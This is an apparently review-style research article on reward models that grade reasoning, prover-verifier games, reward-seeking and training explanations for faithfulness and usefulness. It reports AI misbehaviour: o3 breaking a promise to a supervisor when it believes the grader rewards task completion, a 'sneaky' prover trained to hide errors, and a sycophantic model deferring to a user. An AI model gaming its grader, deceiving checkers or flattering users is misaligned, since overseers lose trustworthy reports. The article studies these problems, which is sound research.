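| Trained on reasons × verdict | 69.1% | 21.2% |

The difference in creative writing is well outside the margin of error, while the margins for the hard prompts overlap. Because an LLM judge did the scoring, some of the gain may reflect preferences that the judge and the reward model share. The test also doesn't show whether the language model's own reasoning became sounder.

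### Learning from written feedback

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by another Alibaba team, measured how often reward models reach the right verdict for bad reasons. On HelpSteer3, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, models almost never reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

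The researchers attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. Suppose a judge can work out half of the cases and guesses the rest. With two options, it gets 75% right, and a third of its correct verdicts are lucky. If a mathematics problem has 1,000 equally plausible answers, guessing adds only 0.05 percentage points to accuracy, and about one correct answer in 1,000 is lucky. Guesses succeed much more often on multiple-choice mathematics questions, so some developers remove these from training data or rewrite them as open questions.

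Having many possible answers protects against guessing but not against mistakes that happen to lead to the right result, such as "2 days in a day" or dividing by *x*. The figures for reward models may also be too high. The researchers counted a critique as flawed if it overlapped too little with the human critique, so a valid objection the person had missed would count against the model.

They relied on human critiques because models evaluated a critique more accurately when they could compare it with a person's. On 49 cases that they had checked themselves, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged correctly whether a critique was sound 73% of the time. When it instead compared the critique's main points with a person's, its accuracy was 92%. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49% and 86%. The sample is small, but the differences are large.

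Their training reward adds a bonus for good reasons where the Qwen study multiplies:

| Verdict | Reasons | Added bonus | Reasons × verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Match the human's | 1 + λ | Up to 1 |
| Right | Don't match | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Either | 0 | 0 |

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. A lucky guess still earns 1, so the pressure to give good reasons is weaker than with multiplication. But a model that can't yet match human reasons can still learn to give better verdicts, whereas multiplication would leave it with no reward.

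Most preference data comes without written feedback, so the researchers trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from a critique. It learned from the cases with human feedback and supplied the reward for the others. They had to keep updating it during training, because its accuracy fell as the critiques changed. Rewarding reasons only in the cases with human feedback worked worse than rewarding verdicts alone in every case, perhaps because the reward then measured different things in the two parts of the data.

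The reward for reasons raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven tests from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper reports an increase to 64.8%, but the seven scores in its table average 63.4%. The critiques also used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often and "clear" and "comprehensive" less often.

Some of the later benefits were measured without relying on a judge's preferences. When the reasons-based reward model chose the best of eight programs written by another model, its choices passed the HumanEval+ tests 86.0% of the time, compared with 75.0% for a reward model trained on verdicts alone. The difference was smaller with fewer programs to choose from. On MATH-500, the figures were 67.6% and 66.0%. The researchers also trained language models with the two reward models. On average, four LLM judges preferred the responses of the model trained with the reasons-based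 reward model by 52% to 39%, even though its responses were shorter during training.

### Honest and misleading provers

People can't write feedback on solutions they can't follow, and rewarding only correct answers can make solutions harder to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained an OpenAI model on school mathematics with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately than solutions from before training.

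To keep solutions easy to check, the researchers set up a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a verifier, which estimates whether they are correct. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when prompted to be helpful and with incorrect ones when prompted to be "sneaky."

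Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trained in both roles against the new verifier.

The verifier therefore kept learning from the errors that had fooled earlier verifiers. Ideally, the helpful prover is always correct and convincing, and no prover of the same kind can convince the verifier of a wrong answer. The researchers proved that a certain equilibrium of the game meets both conditions if the prover can be any function. Real language models don't satisfy this assumption, so the proof motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works for them.

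The reward that worked best compares a solution's verifier score with the average for other solutions to the same problem in the same role. With *V*′ as the difference,

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the answer fits the role,}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the answer doesn't fit the role,}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0. \end{cases}$$

The helpful prover is penalized more for a wrong answer when its solution is more convincing. An ordinary reward model that missed the error would instead reward the solution for being convincing.

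Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people checked its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as those of the original model, and many more were correct. It still solved fewer problems than the model trained only on answers, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

They suggest that one model could reason in any form and another could turn the result into a clear solution, which might reduce the tax. The solution would then be an explanation written after the fact, but that fits their aim, because they use "legibility" to mean that people can check the solution, whether or not it shows how the prover reasoned.

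The sneaky prover also improved. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones might contain a single wrong equation in otherwise sound work. In a pilot study with design flaws, people caught fewer of the errors in later rounds. The sneaky prover could supply difficult examples for training other checkers, but it is also a model trained to mislead.

The results depended on the verifier's size and how the prover was rewarded. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable, while one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that people found hard to check. The researchers also tried giving the prover the verifier's score only when its answer fit its role, and a fixed penalty otherwise, much like the gate in SCOPE-RL. This worked worse, possibly because the two roles developed different styles and the verifier learned to recognize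 the style instead of checking the mathematics.

In another version, the prover had no roles and was trained only to maximize the verifier's score, as in ordinary RLHF with a reward model that developers keep updating. The verifier became harder to fool, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. This result also comes from a flawed pilot study. All the experiments used school mathematics problems with known answers, so they don't show whether the method would work for advice or moral questions.

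### When the model learns what the grader wants

Each of these methods depends on a grader that can be wrong. *EST-PRM* (2026) edited solutions without affecting their correctness and found that the scores of public process reward models changed anyway. Models from Qwen and DeepSeek were most sensitive to extra steps, while Math-Shepherd and a Skywork model were most sensitive to position. Developers can try to correct known weaknesses like these, as with the style corrections for ordinary reward models. But a model may also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and producing it.

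*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this strategy. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

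Two copies of a model were fine-tuned on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish a coding task. The researchers compared an early and a late version of o3 from a reinforcement learning run focused on capabilities, without safety training. These are the rates at which each version broke its promise:

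| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version looks very honest when it expects the grader to reward honesty, so its good behavior in that case is weak evidence of how it would behave under another grader. In some runs, its chain of thought included explicit reasoning about what the grader would accept.

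A second experiment used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four versions of o3, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set users against the leadership instead, the results changed much less between versions. This counts against the idea that later versions responded more strongly to any document.

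A model can also take its grader into account without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, which monitored the model's activations and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. These signs appeared even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The run was not preference training, and the researchers did not test a grader that scores reasoning. If the same tendency extends to such graders, a model might check its steps or cite specific evidence only because it expects a reward. Multiplying the scores for reasons and verdict wouldn't reveal this, because the model would still earn the full reward.

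The same method could test for it. Researchers could, for example, lead one copy of a model to believe that the grader of its reasoning rewards careful checking, and another to believe that the grader rewards a confident tone. They could then count the invalid steps in each copy's solutions. If the copy that expects a reward for confidence makes more invalid steps, how carefully the model reasons depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

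## Rewarding explanations that predict what the model will do

A grader that reads only an explanation can check whether its steps are valid but not whether they determined the answer. Some researchers therefore reward explanations for matching how the model behaves when the question changes. Others reward explanations that help readers make good decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls this quality utility and distinguishes it from plausibility and faithfulness.

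### Telling the reward model what changed the answer

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) found that ordinary preference training can make explanations less faithful. They gave Llama 3.1 8B algebra questions and a "math book" of solutions, and told it not to use the solutions. In a second task, BiasQA, the model had to choose a pronoun for someone such as a toolmaker and avoid stereotypes about the profession.

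The researchers removed the forbidden information and asked again to see whether the model had relied on it. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when the information was present and the explanation didn't mention using it.

An ordinary reward model gives a high score to a correct answer that hides its source and a lower one to an answer that admits it. The researchers therefore changed what the reward model read. When removing the information changed a correct or stereotypical answer, they added a sentence to the response admitting that the model had used it. The reward model could then penalize hidden use as well as open use. They ran DPO on the pairs it chose and measured the share of unfaithful explanations:

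| Task and reward model | Before DPO | DPO, ordinary reward | DPO, added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math book, 8B | 24.8% | 25.7% | 22.8% |
| Math book, 27B | 24.8% | 27.2% | 23.6% |
| BiasQA, 8B | 13.7% | 13.2% | 7.4% |
| BiasQA, 27B | 13.7% | 20.8% | 12.3% |

Ordinary DPO clearly increased unfaithfulness in only one of these four cases. When the researchers took the majority answer of 16 samples instead, unfaithfulness also rose on the math book task, from 27% to 34%. The added sentence lowered the rate in every row, partly because the BiasQA model came to rely less on the profession. This method works only when developers know which information to test and can remove it cleanly.

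### Comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, used feature attribution to estimate how much each word of a question contributed to an output, without having to choose a suspected influence in advance. Their main method, LIME, hides different combinations of words 500 times and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the output's probability.

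They applied LIME to the model's answer and then to each of five explanations it wrote afterwards. An explanation scores well if the words that mattered most to the answer also mattered most to the explanation. The score is the Spearman rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where *m* is the number of words and *dᵢ* is the difference between the two ranks of word *i*. With four words, swapping the top two gives 0.8, and reversing the whole order gives −1. In one example, "sails" and "windy" contributed most to the answer "windy". The best explanation said that wind fills sails and scored 0.25, while the worst dwelt on calm seas and scored 0.08.

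The researchers used the highest-scoring explanation of each five as the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response, then ran DPO. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions:

| | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of five explanations | 0.050 | 0.079 | +57.2% |
| Average of five | 0.182 | 0.206 | +13.0% |
| Best of five | 0.313 | 0.335 | +6.9% |
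| Accuracy of answers | 70.3% | 69.7% | −0.9% |

The largest percentage increase comes from a very low starting point. Each correlation rose by only 0.02 or 0.03, and the average remained weak. The rejected explanations were essential to the improvement, because supervised fine-tuning on the preferred ones alone lowered the average to 0.107.

The gains carried over when the researchers trained the same model on one dataset and tested it on another. The average correlation rose by 11–14%, but accuracy fell in all four tests, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. A different model, Qwen2.5 7B, hardly improved even on ECQA, where its worst-case score went from 0.1083 to 0.1087.

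A more basic problem is that attribution methods are approximations and disagree with each other. Admoni and colleagues compared LIME with a method based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. The two methods agreed on the best of five explanations only about 20% of the time, no more often than chance. Training on one method's scores did little to improve scores on the other.

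The researchers argue that the model did not exploit quirks of the method, since cosine similarity, a measure they did not train on, also rose. But cosine similarity uses the same LIME estimates, so errors in those estimates could raise both scores. The gains mostly disappeared under a different attribution method, which is a more independent check.

### Training on predictions of behavior

Another approach rewards an explanation for helping someone predict the model's answers to changed questions. Chen and colleagues had used this only as a test. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, first did this with questions that contained hints, such as a professor's opinion about the answer. A second model read the original model's reasoning and predicted what the original model would answer without the hint. If the prediction was wrong,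 the original model rewrote its reasoning until the prediction was right. Training then made the rewritten reasoning more likely and the original reasoning less likely.

On a set of logic questions, the second model caught 87% of hint-driven answers, up from 12%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. That low rate shows that the trained model, GPT-OSS-120B, had not simply learned to attribute its answer to a hint whenever one was present.

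One question was whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut after he had said he was saving it. The user suggested that it wasn't, and the model agreed both before and after training. Before training, it reasoned that the act was minor. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." Only the rationale changed, as in the pen example, but here the new one shows why the model gave its answer. The model was still sycophantic because the reward didn't penalize deferring to the user.

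The results were much weaker with more general changes, such as asking the same question about a different substance. Prediction accuracy rose by about two points, and on two of four datasets the gain came from answers that were easier to predict even without the reasoning. Training on hints didn't help with these general changes, nor did training on general changes help with hints. Training on hints also helped little with hints *against* an option, where a score combining detections and false alarms rose from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favor of one.

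Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, rewarded models for describing their behavior in general terms. In one experiment, a model learned to imitate flips of 100 biased coins, each with its own name, and had to state each coin's probability of heads. If the model's own flips contained *h* heads out of *n*, a stated probability *b* earned

$$R = h\log b + (n-h)\log(1-b).$$

If seven of ten flips are heads, the reward is −6.1 for stating a probability of 0.7, −6.9 for 0.5 and −7.6 for 0.9. The reward is highest when the stated probability matches the flips, and confident wording can't raise it. *R*², which measures how well the stated probabilities matched the model's flips, rose from 0.24 to 0.64 on coins left out of this training.

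In a second experiment, the model wrote rules describing when it would refuse a request. After training, another model that read these rules predicted refusals correctly 92% of the time, up from 36%. The researchers also did the reverse, training the model to behave as its rules described. This cut its failure rate on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%.

Training can raise consistency by changing the explanations or the behavior, so a rise doesn't show which one improved. The behavior can also match the explanation and still be bad. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses every prompt containing the word "bomb" and no others. If the model states this rule, its explanation is accurate and useful to an auditor, even though the rule is poor.

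Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for behavior that nobody had planted. For example, in 26 of 30 runs, Gemma 3 27B said that the function call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only 1 of 30 runs, so the names had caused the mistake.

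The researchers used thousands of such experiments to train two Qwen models to say whether a given edit would change their own behavior. Both models improved on new cases, including prompts from a different source and planted hints. After training, they were about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations but had no access to the Qwen models' internals.

The researchers then trained each of two small models on data about itself and on data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behavior as accurately as the other predicted its own behavior. A model can therefore learn to predict its own behavior as an outside observer would, so accurate predictions don't show that it has access to its own decision process.

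Training on full explanations worked less well than training on yes-or-no predictions. The explanations helped weak models predict the trained model's behavior, but misled strong models with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

### Rewarding good decisions

Readers often want help with a decision more than an account of the model. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.6 27B to help people tell whether a person or an AI wrote a short post. The model's explanations listed features to look for and gave no verdict.

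The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers who had read explanations from other models. They then trained a simulator to predict what people would decide after reading a given post and explanation. If *q* is the predicted probability of a correct decision, the explanation earns

$$R = \max\{1+\ln q,\,-5\}.$$

An explanation expected to lead 90% of readers to the right decision earns a reward of 0.89. The reward falls to 0.31 if the expected share is 50%, and to −1.30 if it is 10%. The logarithm penalizes badly misleading explanations heavily, and the floor of −5 limits the effect of extreme predictions. Training also included small penalties for length and for moving away from the starting model.

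The decision reward differs from a reward for agreement with the model. Suppose the model mistakes an AI-written post for a human one, and its explanation convinces 90% of readers. A reward for agreement would be high, but the decision reward would be −1.30 because it depends on who wrote the post. The decision reward also differs from a reward for the explanation a judge prefers, since a judge can prefer an explanation that leads people to the wrong decision.

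The final test used 693 real people instead of the simulator. These are their estimated accuracies, adjusted for differences between participants and between posts:

| Training signal for the explanations | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulator trained on human decisions | 63.7% |
| Simulator trained on an LLM's decisions | 55.1% |
| DPO on an LLM judge's preferences | 51.0% |

The LLM judge probably contributed to the poor result in the last row. Even for AI-written posts, the judge preferred explanations that hinted at a human author in over 83% of cases. The comparison might have given a different result with human preferences, which the researchers did not test.

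The reward doesn't require the explanation to be faithful. Explanations may also work partly by hinting at the answer, since "neatly balanced" suggests an AI and "informal" suggests a person. People who follow such hints can decide correctly without learning to recognize AI writing. When an LLM replaced the volunteers, it was right 76.4% of the time, so people might have done even better if the model had simply given them its verdict. The study covers only one task, and the method needs known correct answers for training.

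### Higher scores without better explanations

A developer could also train directly on the faithfulness tests that edit a model's reasoning. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, a chapter of the thesis on varied explanations, examined what such training rewards. The researchers sampled several chains of thought for each question and scored them on one test. They trained the model on the best and worst chains with DPO, or on the best alone with supervised fine-tuning, and then evaluated it on the other tests.

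Four of the tests came from Lanham and colleagues: cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing it and replacing it with filler. Training on one of these tests improved the result on another in 96 of 144 comparisons. But training on inserted mistakes made the paraphrasing result worse in 8 of 12 cases. A model that reacts more strongly to changes in its reasoning may also react to changes in wording, which it should ignore.

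Another test removes the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's parameters and checks whether the answer changes. Training on this test improved results on the other tests more reliably, in 47 of 55 comparisons, though the researchers left out one configuration that had done badly. The test takes about 20 minutes per response, compared with about 0.04 seconds for the test that cuts the reasoning short.

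The researchers then read the responses from Qwen2.5 7B, covering 27 questions, whose scores had risen most on the four editing tests. On 15 of these questions, the response had one of the largest gains on at least two tests, usually because its reasoning now fitted its answer better. Four of these 15 responses gave a wrong answer.

One question was about which wheel would stop a car soonest. Before training, the model's reasoning favored dry brake pads, but it chose wet ones. After training, it still chose wet ones, and its explanation was now that water increases friction by acting "as a bonding agent". Its score on the test that cuts reasoning short rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The answer may have depended more on the reasoning, but the reasoning was false. As in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, readers had also lost the contradiction that could have warned them.

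Other gains seem to come from rearranging or trimming the text. On a question about inherited fur color, the model gave the decisive reason at the start before training. After training, it went through the options first, and its score rose from 0.00 to 0.96. The paper presents this as less rationalization, but a model could delay its main reason without changing how it chose the answer. Eight responses that were correct both before and after training improved only on the inserted-mistake test. The main change in them was length, which fell from an average of 899 characters to 730.

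These are extreme cases from one model, so they don't show how common such changes are. Average response length changed little in most of the training runs the paper measured. Accuracy on the easier of the two datasets rose after every run, so some of the training may have improved the reasoning itself.

### What a held-out test would have to show

A convincing test would first measure how well a reader can predict the model's answers without an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does this by having a predictor guess once without the explanation and once with it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar two-step design with people and LLM judges. Two training runs could then produce the same final accuracy for different reasons:

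| Correct predictions | Before training | After run A | After run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | 70% | 78% | 70% |
| With the explanation | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| Added by the explanation | 5 points | 5 points | 13 points |

Run A made the model more predictable, and run B made its explanations more informative. Hase and Potts saw a result like run A's on the two datasets where the answers themselves had become easier to predict.

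The test should also change the prompt in ways that training didn't. If the model was trained on hints in favor of an option, the test could use hints against one, paraphrases, and edits that don't affect the answer. Without the last kind, a model could score well by claiming that everything in the prompt influenced it.

Researchers can separate better explanations from changed answers by having the original and trained models explain the same answers. When Admoni and colleagues had the trained Llama 3.1 8B explain the original model's answers, the average correlation rose from 0.182 to 0.202 on ECQA but fell from 0.195 to between 0.183 and 0.188 on CODAH, a dataset not used in training. Part of the improvement on new questions therefore depended on the trained model also giving the answers.

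People should also judge explanations for right and wrong answers separately. If a new explanation for a wrong answer, such as wet brake pads, scores higher on faithfulness but convinces more people, the training has made that error more dangerous. A useful explanation would help readers reject the wrong answer, or at least show them which claim to check.

Reading a model's internals can't yet replace these tests. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for interpreting activations, and none helped it predict which edits would change a model's behavior. Some explanations are also hard to test by editing the prompt. If a model says it behaved well for ethical reasons but may have suspected it was being tested, there may be no edit that removes only that suspicion to show whether its behavior changes.
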